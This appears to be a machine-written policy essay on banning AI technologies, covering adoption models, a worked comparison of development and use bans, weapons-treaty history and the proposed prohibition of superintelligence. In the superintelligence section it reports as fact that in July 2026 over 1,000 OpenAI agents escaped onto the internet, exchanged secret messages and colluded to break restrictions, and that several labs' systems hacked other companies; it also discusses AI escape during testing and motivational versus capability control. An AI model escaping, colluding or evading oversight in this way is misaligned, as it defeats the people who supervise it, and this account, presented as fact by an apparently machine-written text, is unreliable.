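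A sector should switch to the technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss depends on how likely a disaster is at that moment, how likely the sector is to be stuck with the technology, and how much damage would follow. The longer people go without seeing a disaster, the more confident they become that none will happen. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology causes a disaster once every ten years on average. After ten years without a disaster, that chance falls to about 27 per cent, and after twenty to about 12 per cent. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology slowly at first, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage.

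In this model, faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it causes harm, and a short delay matters little if the eventual benefits are enormous. The assumption about damage fits disinformation or cyberattacks, but not the danger that a weapon will mistake a farmer for a soldier, which should shrink as the weapon improves.

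Acemoglu and Lensman find that, in their model, private companies adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They suggest that it may help to prohibit the technology's use in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough. This would be a moratorium limited to specific sectors, and it could be justified without claiming that the technology will never be safe.

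Their case for delay depends on people learning about the danger as time passes, however little anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that harms appear only in real use and that wider use reveals them sooner.

Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, and has a 40 per cent chance of also causing damage of 30 in each. Its expected value in the first period is 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −2, so a cautious regulator would reject it. But full adoption reveals whether it is harmful. The regulator withdraws it if it is, and otherwise people get the benefit again. If a benefit in the second period counts for 90 per cent of one now, the expected benefit from that period is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.4. The total is 3.4, so adopting the technology is better than avoiding it.

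If the regulator cannot withdraw the technology, full adoption has an expected value of −3.8, and the best choice is not to adopt it at all. With a 30 per cent chance of harm, the best choice is to start at about 59 per cent of full adoption. (These figures follow from the payoffs in Gans's model. The thresholds printed in the 2024 draft do not match those payoffs and seem to contain algebraic slips.)

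### The case for waiting

Gans's result is the best argument for waiting for evidence. If harms show up only in use, a ban prevents a government from learning whether it needs the ban. If people can also reverse adoption, early mistakes are tolerable. Courts can then deal with any harm, and in another paper Gans finds that liability after the fact works better than restrictions in advance in many situations. Programs that recommend films or sort email fit these conditions well.

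The argument for waiting is weaker when failures are hard to see, as with software that judges job applicants' enthusiasm. Such software might be widely used for years without complaints, and a regulator would be wrong to take the lack of complaints as evidence that it works.

Autonomous weapons are the least suited to waiting for evidence. Human Rights Watch argues that engineers could correct some faults only after a weapon had encountered a situation nobody had prepared it for, and that civilians or friendly troops might die in the meantime. Engineers would learn from the weapon's use, but the people harmed would not have agreed to take part. Armies may keep the weapon even after its faults appear, and the makers and governments responsible are often immune from lawsuits.

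Anderson and Waxman oppose both a ban and a wait-and-see approach. When they wrote in 2013, some of the relevant technology already existed or was close, and some of it raised legal problems even during research. They feared that designs and opinions would both become fixed, and that countries would settle on either an unrealistic ban or almost no rules at all. They also expected autonomy to arrive in small steps, as software took over one function after another. They argued that this makes a forbidden weapon hard to define in a treaty. It is also a reason not to wait, because a government that plans to act when autonomous weapons arrive may never notice a clear point at which they do.

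They were nearly as wary of acting too fast. A treaty written early might become obsolete as the technology changed, or be too vague to matter, so they preferred voluntary standards that governments could revise as they learned more. They therefore took both halves of Collingridge's dilemma seriously, but voluntary standards may not restrain a government that expects to gain from ignoring them.

### A worked comparison

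A simple calculation shows how much depends on the word "never". It compares a development ban with a use ban that allows testing and ends if the technology proves competent. Five quantities matter:

- p is the chance that the technology will eventually be competent.
- B is the benefit if it is competent.
- H is the harm if people use it while it is incompetent.
- q is the chance of leakage, meaning that somebody uses an incompetent version despite the use ban, because the law allowed its development.
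- D is the cost of a development ban, such as enforcement and lost civilian research.

Under a use ban, society gains B with probability p. With probability 1 − p the technology is incompetent, and society then suffers H if it leaks. The expected value is pB − (1 − p)qH. A development ban prevents both the benefit and the harm, so its value is −D. The development ban is therefore better when

(1 − p)qH > pB + D.

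Let B = 100, H = 200 and D = 2, all in the same unit. If q = 0.1, the development ban is the better choice when p is below 0.15. If q = 0.02, it is better only when p is below about 0.02. The table includes other values of q and a second column for a harm ten times as great.

| Chance of leakage (q) | Development ban wins if p is below (H = 200) | Development ban wins if p is below (H = 2,000) |
|---|---|---|
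| 0.01 | Never wins | 0.15 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.85 |

Under these assumptions, a development ban can be justified without claiming that AI will never be competent. With H = 200 and q = 0.1, the ban is still the better policy if machines have a 10 per cent chance of success, because the expected harm from leakage is 18, while the lost benefit and the cost of the ban total 12.

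Even a correct "never" is not enough to justify the development ban. Suppose p = 0, so that machines will certainly never succeed, and q = 0.02. The expected harm from leakage is then 4. If the development ban would itself do more harm than that, the use ban is better even though the technology is useless, because it prevents nearly all the technology's harm while doing less harm itself.

The claim that AI can never do a task makes the most difference when leakage is unlikely but not negligible. With H = 200 and q = 0.02, even a 5 per cent chance of competence reverses the result. With H = 2,000 and q = 0.3, it hardly matters whether that chance is zero or 50 per cent, so campaigners do not need to insist on "never".

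### What the calculation omits

The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that a development ban works perfectly. To put Anderson and Waxman's objection in numbers, suppose instead that there is an 8 per cent chance that somebody breaks the development ban and uses an incompetent machine, compared with 10 per cent under the use ban. The development ban then reduces the risk by only two percentage points, and the threshold for p falls from 0.15 to about 0.02.

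If testers also mistakenly approve one in twenty incompetent systems, the threshold rises from about 0.02 to about 0.10 when q = 0.02. The chance of leakage may also depend on p, because a weapon that almost works is more tempting to use than one that clearly doesn't.

The benefit B is uncertain even if the machine is competent. Competent weapons might save civilians in each battle but make wars more frequent. If these effects cancelled out, B would be zero, and with q = 0.02 the development ban would be the better choice whenever p was below 0.5. Someone who thinks it wrong for any machine to decide to kill would not count the benefit this way.

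The threshold also depends on timing. A benefit of 100 that is thirty years away is worth only about 40 now if its value falls by 3 per cent a year. With q = 0.1 and harm in the near future, that raises the threshold from 0.15 to about 0.30. The calculation assumes that the development ban is permanent. A moratorium would give up less of the benefit, but it might only postpone the harm.

Averaging outcomes makes a small chance of disaster equivalent to a modest certain loss, but many people don't regard them as equivalent. Buchak argues that it can be reasonable to give bad outcomes extra weight, and that people choosing for others whose attitude to risk they don't know should be as cautious as a reasonable person could be. One of her formulas squares the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. If p = 0.05 and q = 0.02, the use ban has an expected value of 1.2, compared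 with −2 for the development ban. Squaring reduces the 98.1 per cent chance of avoiding disaster to 96.2 per cent, and the 5 per cent chance of the benefit to 0.25 per cent. The value of the use ban then falls to about −7.3, which makes the development ban the better option under this formula.

If nobody trusts any estimate of p or q, maximin selects the development ban, because its worst outcome is −2 and the use ban's is −200. Minimax regret also selects the development ban when B = 100, because it could turn out at most 102 worse than the use ban, while the use ban could turn out 198 worse than the development ban. If B were 300, the development ban's largest regret would be 302, so minimax regret would select the use ban, while maximin would still select the development ban.

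The calculation also leaves out consequences that nobody has thought of. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) examines the argument that an analysis limited to known risks makes a new technology look too safe if most surprises are unpleasant. Precaution is then the better choice if the safe option's advantage in unforeseen circumstances, weighted by how seriously the decision maker takes them, exceeds the risky option's advantage in foreseen ones. Making this comparison still requires someone to judge how bad the surprises could be.

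It is probably easier to study q than p. Researchers can check how often governments and companies have broken the many bans already imposed on them, whereas evidence about p has to come from forecasts of machines that do not exist yet.

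## Choosing between a ban on development and a ban on use

The choice between a development ban and a use ban depends heavily on leakage, the banned use of a technology that was legal to develop. Governments have written weapons treaties of both kinds, and the history of those treaties gives some idea of when and why leakage happens.

### What five treaties prohibit

In 1899 delegates at a peace conference in The Hague signed *Declaration (IV,1)*, a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. It covered only use, and only in wars between states that had joined it. The Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* recounts that Captain Crozier, an American delegate, feared that balloons were too hard to steer and that their explosives might fall on non-combatants. The delegates made the ban temporary rather than permanent because they expected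 more accurate airships soon.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 also covered only use, so states could lawfully keep germs and poison gas if they did not use them in war. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 supplemented it, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN's disarmament office. Under the 1972 text, published by the security organisation NTI, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may therefore keep a small amount of anthrax to test a vaccine, but would struggle to justify keeping a tonne.

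The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 similarly restricts toxic chemicals according to their purpose. *Fundamental Provisions*, a summary by India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), says the convention covers everything from development to use, including military preparations for use.

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers covers only the use and transfer of lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. The 1997 landmine convention covers development as well as use. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) suggest that the convention's drafters wanted the stigma that a complete ban creates, so they put the complicated exceptions into the definitions.

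| Treaty | What it prohibits | Main exceptions | Duration | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon declaration, 1899 | Use, in wars between members | Wars that a non-member joins | Five years | Lapsed in 1905 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Development, production, stockpiling, transfer | Agents for medical, protective or other peaceful purposes | Unlimited | Most members comply, but the Soviet Union ran a secret programme |
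| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Development, production, stockpiling, transfer, use | Chemicals for permitted purposes, in matching quantities | Unlimited | Members destroyed their declared stocks by 2023, but Syria used gas after joining |
| Blinding laser protocol, 1995 | Use and transfer | Other military lasers, even if they blind someone incidentally | Unlimited | No use in war by 2015 |
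| Landmine convention, 1997 | Development, production, stockpiling, transfer, use | Anti-vehicle mines, and a few mines for training in clearance | Unlimited | Most members complied, but five of Russia's neighbours left in 2025 and 2026 |

The table does not show which kind of ban states violate less. The Soviet Union broke a development ban on a huge scale, while nobody used blinding lasers in war even though any state could lawfully have developed them. But few armies badly wanted blinding lasers, so the protocol's good record may be due more to low demand than to its wording.

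### How leakage happens

Human Rights Watch argues that an army that has paid for a weapon is reluctant to give it up. Even if the army intends to obey a ban on use, it may still use the weapon when it is losing a war. This happened with submarines. Between the world wars, states agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before its crew was safe. But a submarine that surfaced to let sailors into lifeboats was easy to ram or shell, and Scharre and Lamberth note that states abandoned restraint once war exposed such practical difficulties.

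Weapons also reach people who never accepted the ban. Human Rights Watch expects that repressive governments and armed groups would acquire autonomous weapons and override any limits in the software. Such weapons are easier to acquire because a thief can copy a targeting program without anyone noticing.

Under a ban on use alone, a state can lawfully develop a weapon and may then need only an order to start using it. A state that has obeyed a development ban must first design, test and manufacture the weapon, which gives other governments time to react if they notice.

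Arms races make it more likely that weapons developed lawfully will be used despite a ban on use. When development is lawful, each government has to guess how far its rivals have progressed, and Human Rights Watch warns that governments afraid of falling behind would deploy weapons with untested or outdated features. But if rivals cannot check on one another, a ban on development may only lead them to develop the weapons in secret.

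The effect of stigma is harder to judge. Human Rights Watch hopes a ban would stigmatise development as well as use. It quotes an open letter in which AI researchers wrote that most chemists and biologists have no interest in building weapons. However, the Soviet Union found thousands of scientists willing to work on germ weapons.

A use ban can hold even among armies that own the weapon, as the history of poison gas shows. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the Geneva Protocol would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it. Scharre and Lamberth point out that Germany murdered people with gas during the Second World War but never used it against powers that could retaliate in kind. Syria's government later gassed its own people, who could not retaliate. A use ban on autonomous weapons might likewise restrain two well-armed rivals but fail to protect civilians from a dictator.

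### What a development ban gives up

AI has far more civilian uses than nerve gas. Scharre and Lamberth compare it with electricity and the internal combustion engine. They think a treaty against all military AI would be as impractical as a nineteenth-century promise to keep industrial technology out of war. Such a promise would have raised the question of whether soldiers could travel by train. States did prohibit particular industrial products, such as exploding bullets, and Scharre and Lamberth think states could also prohibit particular uses of AI.

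Compliance with either kind of ban is hard to verify when the forbidden feature is autonomy, because a bomb with sophisticated software looks the same as one without it. In *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof mentions conflicting reports about how autonomous a South Korean sentry gun, the SGR-A1, was. An inspector could examine the software, but engineers could install a different version afterward.

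Scharre and Lamberth therefore consider rules about things that outsiders can see. States that feared swarms of small drones hunting people could prohibit all small armed drones, including remote-controlled ones. This would be easier to check, but it would take away weapons that armies already rely on. Another problem with a development ban is that much of the work happens on ordinary computers. Governments could instead control the specialised chips that large AI systems need, since few companies can make them, but Scharre and Lamberth consider the future of that supply chain highly uncertain.

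A development ban also stops most tests, so after twenty years there might still be no machine able to judge proportionality. Supporters could then mistake this effect of the ban for evidence that such a machine is impossible.

A treaty could reduce the problem by exempting tests of software alone. For example, military lawyers could assess a program's judgments about recorded attacks without connecting the program to a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention makes a comparable exception for protective research. This exception is risky because an army preparing to defend against a germ may do many of the same experiments as one preparing to use it.

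### Banning only work intended for the weapon

Human Rights Watch's proposed ban on development would cover only work that is intended for fully autonomous weapons or usable only in them. This would protect civilian research fairly well, but the ban might stop very little.

Suppose a company trains a vision system to recognise people and vehicles, and sells it to makers of cars and warehouse robots. The system has many uses and nobody intends it for weapons, so the ban does not apply. An army then installs it on a remote-controlled drone to help the operator find targets. The ban still does not apply, because Human Rights Watch exempts weapons that leave the decision to fire to a person. The only illegal step is the last one, in which an engineer changes the software so that the drone can fire without the operator's approval, and this may take a few days.

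The more capable general-purpose AI becomes, the less such a ban would delay a government that decided to break it. The ban would still have some effect, because the army could not openly sign contracts for the final step, test the weapon with live ammunition or train soldiers to use it. Few commanders would want to depend on an untested weapon.

Intentions are also hard to prove. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, the quantity of an agent can indicate its purpose. The number of copies of a computer program is not similar evidence, because one copy can easily be duplicated. Inspectors might learn more from the training data, since a carmaker, for example, would have trouble explaining why it had labelled thousands of photographs by military rank.

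A ban on developing emotion recognition products would also miss general AI assistants. An assistant that can describe photographs may be able to guess whether a job applicant looks bored, even if nobody designed it to do that. A ban on using AI to judge applicants' emotions would cover this case. To prevent this ability from arising at all, a government would have to restrict the development of general-purpose systems, and the ban would no longer be narrow.

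### The blinding-laser precedent

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presents the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a model for autonomous weapons. It points out that governments then had similar worries that a ban would restrict legitimate technology. Japan wanted to keep lasers for guidance and measurement, and the United States for targeting and range-finding. These uses remained lawful, and lasers later became routine in eye surgery.

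Proliferation was another argument for the protocol. The Red Cross warned that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle and that mass production was about to begin. Experts at a Red Cross meeting expected rich countries to keep their monopoly for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch believes this risk helped persuade armies that they would be safer if nobody had the weapon than if everybody did. The same reasoning could apply to autonomous weapons, which may be cheap to copy.

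Human Rights Watch acknowledges that blinding lasers were one type of weapon, while "fully autonomous weapons" are a broad class. It also acknowledges that autonomous weapons could revolutionise war, which blinding lasers would not have done. It concludes that this makes a ban on autonomous weapons more urgent.

In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), Crootof replies that the same differences make a ban less likely to succeed. She combines her own study of past bans with one by Sean Watts, another legal scholar, and lists twelve factors that help a ban succeed, including a weapon that is ineffective or replaceable, a clear and narrow prohibition, and violations that others can identify. She finds that only one of the twelve, public campaigning, favours a ban on autonomous weapons. States gave up blinding lasers knowing exactly what they were losing,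 and they could still dazzle enemies temporarily. They are even allowed to kill people with lasers, which Crootof calls "morally bizarre".

Human Rights Watch mainly argues that a ban is needed, and Crootof that states would not accept or obey one. Both may be right, because a weapon that would transform war is more dangerous and harder to give up. Crootof drew her list from a few treaties whose outcomes she already knew, so it has not been tested as a method of prediction. She also concedes that states have largely stopped using chemical weapons despite their military value. But her list gives good reason to doubt that states would repeat the success with lasers.

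The protocol is also a weak precedent for a development ban, because it does not prohibit development. The Pentagon cancelled its research on blinding lasers after campaigners lobbied against it, shortly before states adopted the protocol. Political pressure and the prospect of a use ban may therefore be enough to end development when an army does not want the weapon much.

Crootof also describes a problem with definitions, which she takes from the researcher Nicolas Marsh. Suppose a treaty defines autonomous weapons as machines that reason as well as people, so that existing missile defences fall outside it. One reason for the ban was that machines cannot make certain legal judgments, but the treaty would prohibit only machines that presumably could. Simpler machines that cannot make those judgments would remain lawful.

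### Fixing the law to one moment

Charles Dunlap, a retired American general and military lawyer, objects to the laser protocol itself. In Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, he argues that banning a particular weapon ties the law to a technological "snapshot in time". The Red Cross justified the protocol partly by saying that blindness was incurable and left people unable to work. Dunlap replies that many blind people live full lives and that bionic eyes are becoming possible, whereas death from a lawful laser is irreversible.

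Dunlap's better example is the landmine convention, which also prohibits "smart" mines that deactivate themselves after a set time. An air force could scatter such mines over a runway to close it for a few days. If the law forbids this, the air force may have to destroy the runway, and relief flights will have nowhere to land after the war. Dunlap would abandon bans on particular technologies and allow any weapon that an army uses within the general laws of war.

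Dunlap's objection is a serious one against a permanent ban based only on a technical failing. If the reason for banning mines is that they kill farmers years after a war, that reason hardly applies to a mine that reliably deactivates itself. But such a mine still cannot tell a child from a soldier while it is active. Dunlap's alternative also leaves each army to judge its own weapons, often in secret. His objection does not apply to a ban on letting machines decide to kill people if supporters would defend the ban however well the machines performed.

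### Why some bans last

Scharre and Lamberth argue that whether arms control succeeds depends on how much states want it and how feasible it is. States want it more when a weapon is horrible and not very useful. Arms control is more feasible when the rule is clear, armies can obey it, governments can check one another's compliance, and only a few states need to agree.

Research on past weapons bans has found that complete bans, such as those on poison gas and exploding bullets, have mostly lasted. Rules that allowed submarines and bombers to attack some targets but not others failed in wartime. This favours complete bans, but a complete ban need not cover development. It could cover one kind of use, as would a rule that no autonomous weapon may ever attack a person. The Red Cross's proposed limits on where and for how long armies may use other autonomous weapons look more like the submarine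 rules, so they may be harder to maintain in a war.

However, states may agree to complete bans mainly on weapons they can do without, and that, rather than completeness, may be why the successful bans lasted. Medieval popes prohibited the use of crossbows against Christians, but the weapon was too effective to give up and was widely used by the end of the twelfth century.

The wording of an early ban matters because nobody knows how the technology will develop. The 1899 ban on projectiles filled with poison gas did not mention canisters, and Germany exploited this gap in the First World War. Scharre and Lamberth recommend that early bans define a weapon by its intended purpose, as the laser protocol does. But intentions are much harder to verify than physical features, so a ban that still applies after the technology changes may be impossible to enforce.

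Even an imperfect early ban can help later negotiators. In 1868 a group of European states renounced explosive bullets. When Britain began making bullets that expanded instead of exploding, other governments argued that these violated the spirit of the earlier agreement. A conference prohibited expanding bullets in 1899, and Britain accepted the rule in 1907. Early attempts to restrict bombing from the air failed badly, but they preserved the idea that civilians should be protected, and states turned that idea into detailed rules in 1977.

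This is a reason to persist after a failed negotiation, but not strong evidence that an early ban will prevent harm soon. The rules on bombing came decades too late to protect the people killed by bombing in the Second World War. The persistence of weapons law also supports Dunlap's objection. If states rarely lift a prohibition once they have adopted it, one based on a mistaken claim that AI can never do something will probably stay in force after the mistake is discovered.

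### Licences, dates, reviews and conditions

A government can restrict development without banning all of it. For example, it could license a few laboratories to test targeting software, require them to publish the results and forbid everyone else to do this work. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly lets each member keep up to a tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medicine and protection.

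Japan controlled firearms in a similar way for about 250 years. Scharre and Lamberth write that the government moved the gunsmiths to one city in 1607, approved almost no orders except its own, and later paid the gunsmiths a salary whether or not they made guns. Firearms remained legal but nearly disappeared from warfare. The policy worked because one government controlled every maker and faced little threat from abroad. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's coastal cannons were more than 200 years old.

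Licences for AI research would be harder to control, because developers work in many countries and can copy software. A defence ministry that wants the weapon might also issue licences too freely. If the laboratories kept their results secret, the public would not see the evidence that was the main reason for allowing the tests.

An expiry date keeps a mistaken ban from lasting forever, but a useful ban may expire too. In 1907 Belgium proposed renewing the balloon declaration. According to *The Peace Convention*, a newspaper report from that August on Papers Past, thirty governments supported the proposal, five, including France and Russia, opposed it, and nine abstained. Aircraft had improved since 1899, and the states that had made the most progress were reluctant to give them up. France, Germany, Italy and Russia are not among the signatories listed in the UK Treaty Series' *International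 Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910). In 1911 an Italian pilot carried out the first bombing from an aeroplane.

The 1899 ban therefore expired too early, when bombing from the air had become more useful but long before it was accurate enough to spare civilians. The renewal was tied to an event instead of a date, and was to last until the close of a third peace conference. That conference never met, so the renewal is formally still in force, although it has had almost no effect on air warfare.

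A ban can be reviewed on a schedule instead of expiring automatically. Article XII of the Biological Weapons Convention called for a conference after five years, which had to consider new scientific developments. States have held nine such conferences since 1980 and plan a tenth for 2027, according to the brochure *Biological Weapons Convention* (2022). But a review may not lead to any change. Amendments to the convention need the support of a majority of members, and even then they bind only the states that accept them. If a review of autonomous weapons required consensus, states could recognise that the technology had changed and still leave the rules as they were.

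Many treaties also let members leave. A state may withdraw from the Biological Weapons Convention on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Such a clause makes governments more willing to join, but it lets them leave when they feel threatened, not when the evidence about a weapon has changed. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left the landmine convention because they feared Russia, though mines still could not distinguish civilians from soldiers.

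A moratorium can end when a technology meets stated conditions instead of on a fixed date. For example, states might ban autonomous weapons from attacking people until independent testers find that a system makes no more unlawful decisions than experienced commanders do in realistic cases its makers have not seen. If the claim is that AI cannot do something yet, such a condition suits it better than a fixed date, because the ban lasts as long as the inability. This works only if the law allows the tests. If a moratorium banned all development until machines proved competent, it could last forever, because nobody would be allowed to build a machine that met the condition.

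Developers might also design a system to pass the test without making it reliable in war, where enemies will try to deceive it. The testers would need to vary the test cases, monitor early use and be able to restore the ban. If a government that wanted the weapon appointed the testers, it would have a reason to choose people who were easily satisfied.

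## A worked assessment: the call to prohibit superintelligence

The most prominent proposed ban on AI development concerns superintelligence. Its supporters agree that nobody should build a superintelligent system now, but disagree about whether anyone could ever build one safely.

### Three arguments for a ban

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made a categorical claim on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026): "If we build general superintelligence, we would not be able to control it." He compares a safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would have to run forever without a mistake, no matter how much it changed or who hacked it. He concludes that a pause is not enough and that the ban must be permanent.

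In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with techniques like today's and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". Developers train a modern AI until it behaves well rather than writing its goals, so it may acquire goals that nobody chose, and a superintelligence with such goals would leave nobody alive to try again. This is a claim about methods, and Yudkowsky has not called the problem unsolvable. *On Controllability of AI* quotes him as saying he would feel "very relaxed" about humanity's chances if people had 200 years and no penalty for failing.

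The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence but makes no forecast. The prohibition would be a moratorium, lasting until there is both "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence will be built "safely and controllably".

| Argument | What "cannot" means | What would answer it | Measure it supports |
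|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | Nobody will ever control a superintelligence | An error in his proofs, or a method that keeps the risk low indefinitely | Permanent ban |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Nobody can build one safely with present methods | Good evidence that a new method works | Ban until the methods change |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Nobody has yet shown that it would be safe | Scientific consensus, together with public support | Moratorium with two conditions |

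### The opposite "never"

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World: Artificial Intelligence without Fear* (2022) that machines will never equal human intelligence. They hold that intelligence is a capacity of the brain and nervous system, a complex system that no mathematical model can reproduce on a computer. If they are right, a law against superintelligence would prohibit something that could never be built.

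The argument assumes that a machine has to model the brain to match what the brain can do. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without modelling his brain, so this assumption needs its own defence. A machine might also be dangerous without matching people at everything. An AI that excelled at hacking, persuasion and weapons design could do enormous damage even if it was very bad at comforting a child.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, criticise sceptics who call advanced AI impossible and infer that nobody needs to prepare for it. They point out that many of today's AI abilities would have seemed impossible a generation ago. The same objection could apply to Yampolskiy's own claim that superintelligence can never be controlled, since researchers might find a method of control that now seems impossible. He would answer that he has proofs, but Landgrebe and Smith also say their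 reasons are mathematical.

The two claims are compatible, since it may be true both that nobody will ever build a superintelligence and that nobody could control one if it existed. A government that gives Landgrebe and Smith an even chance of being right still has to plan for the possibility that they are wrong. If they are right, a ban on superintelligence alone would do little harm, because it would prohibit something impossible. The greater harm would come from restrictions on weaker systems, which lawmakers may add so that the ban takes effect before anyone builds a superintelligence.

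### What counts as a superintelligence

The context paragraph accompanying the Statement describes systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill in the US Congress, sets a lower threshold. The bill would ban any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or could easily be modified to do so. It would also ban any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

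The campaign group ControlAI drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* for the British parliament. The bill, which does not mention human performance, defines a superintelligence as an AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police.

An AI that did most office work as well as a person, but no better, might be illegal under the American bill but lawful under the Statement. A program that could only break into computers might count as a superintelligence in Britain if it could disable the police by doing so.

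The British definition makes Yampolskiy's claim partly true automatically. If a system counts as superintelligent only when it can defeat the authorities, they cannot control it by force. But it might not want to defeat them. *On Controllability of AI* distinguishes capability control, which limits what a system can do, from motivational control, which designs the system not to want to do harm. Most experts regard the first as a temporary measure, so the dispute is mainly about the second. Part of that dispute can be tested now, without building a superintelligence. One testable claim is that developers using the methods of 2026 cannot reliably give their most capable models the goals they intend.

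### How well the claims are supported

Yudkowsky once said that "impossible" can mean either that a mathematical proof rules something out or that "I can't see any way to do that", and that he had always meant the second. *On Controllability of AI* attempts to prove impossibility mathematically, but its proofs cover arbitrary programs and self-defeating orders, not every machine that engineers might design.

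Yampolskiy also sets an unusually high standard. He writes that where extinction is possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety", so by his standard a system is uncontrolled if it might ever make one fatal mistake. Suppose the chance of such a mistake is 0.1 per cent a year and never falls. Humanity then has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century, a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years and almost no chance of surviving ten thousand. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the chance that the mistake never happens is about 98 per cent. A small annual risk makes disaster nearly certain only if it doesn't shrink fast enough, and no theorem shows that the risk from AI can't shrink that fast.

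His engineering argument is more persuasive. Developers of flight-scheduling software can list the likely errors, such as a departure dated after the arrival, and test for them, but nobody can list in advance what might go wrong with a system that invents new physics. He admits that people have never made a human being safe either, but says that humans can restrain one another because they are roughly equal in power. A machine far more intelligent than all of them would end that equality. This is a good reason to expect control to be difficult, though it is still a forecast.

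Other researchers quoted in *On Controllability of AI* were more hopeful. Paul Christiano thought early failures to solve such a problem are weak evidence of how hard it is. Tobias Baumann put the chance of success at about 80 per cent after taking other people's views into account. Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern deep learning, said in an interview that his new research had made him more optimistic about AI safety "by a big margin" (Goldman, 2026). These are opinions, as are most of the pessimistic views. Yampolskiy found in 2020 that neither camp had offered rigorous arguments.

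The claim about present methods has better evidence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes an incident at OpenAI that became public in July 2026. More than 1,000 AI agents found a way onto the internet, sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged that their systems hacked into other companies.

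These incidents show that leading developers do not reliably control their current systems, but not that a more capable system would kill everyone. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whom Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, expected AI to fail in lesser ways before it failed catastrophically, and developers to learn from those failures. He put the chance that things would go well by default at 90 per cent. The 2026 incidents are lesser failures of this kind, but they will help developers avoid a catastrophe only if the lessons still apply to a system that is better at hiding what it does, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

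### The harm, and a possible legal duty

Human extinction would be a grave harm, but estimates of its probability range from almost zero to Yampolskiy's figure of more than 99 per cent. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, note that most experts who warn of extinction do not call it likely, but say that the risk is unclear and cannot be ruled out. In a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers, over a third thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

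The Future of Life Institute also warns of economic displacement, lost liberties and threats to national security. A perfectly controlled superintelligence could cause all of these, since whoever controlled it might gain enormous power over everyone. Evidence that it can be controlled would therefore not be enough, which is a reason for the Statement's second condition. One signatory argues in the post *The perpetual technological cage* that everyone will share the risks of a superintelligence built without global agreement, but not the benefits.

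Druzin and two fellow law professors argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, even though nobody knows how large that risk is. They derive this duty from human rights law, which requires states to protect life, and from the precautionary principle. They regard the latter as a general principle of international law, which would make it binding on states.

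The argument's weak point is its first step, because lawyers still disagree about the precautionary principle's exact content, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. Even if a court accepted every step, a state with a duty to reduce a risk could still choose how to do so, and might use licences, compulsory tests or limits on computing power. The argument counts against doing nothing, but it does not favour a ban over a strict licensing system.

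### Why a use ban might not be enough

An army can test a targeting program on recorded attacks without endangering anyone. But Yampolskiy argues that a superintelligence would be dangerous even during testing, because it might escape before its developers decided whether to release it. If so, development is the most dangerous step, and a law that prohibited only use would allow it.

This is the best reason for a development ban. Leakage would be likely and the harm immense, so by the earlier comparison with a use ban, a development ban would be better even if engineers had a fair chance of achieving control.

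That comparison assumed people would obey the ban. ControlAI's draft covers only activities that take place substantially in the United Kingdom, so it would not stop a company working entirely in California or Shanghai. Yampolskiy thinks only the United States and China could currently build a superintelligence, and that both would have to stop. He says each company expects a rival to take its place if it stops alone.

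The draft would therefore require the British government to seek a treaty whose members would prohibit superintelligence, restrict the resources and abilities that lead to it, accept inspections and press other states to join. In Britain, designated suppliers of AI computing power would have to keep a register of their customers. A developer who found a way to use far fewer chips might still escape notice.

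### What a ban would give up

Yampolskiy expects people to lose little from a ban, because they could still use narrow systems to cure particular diseases or solve other specific problems. Whether he is right depends on how much the law would also restrict AI less capable than superintelligence.

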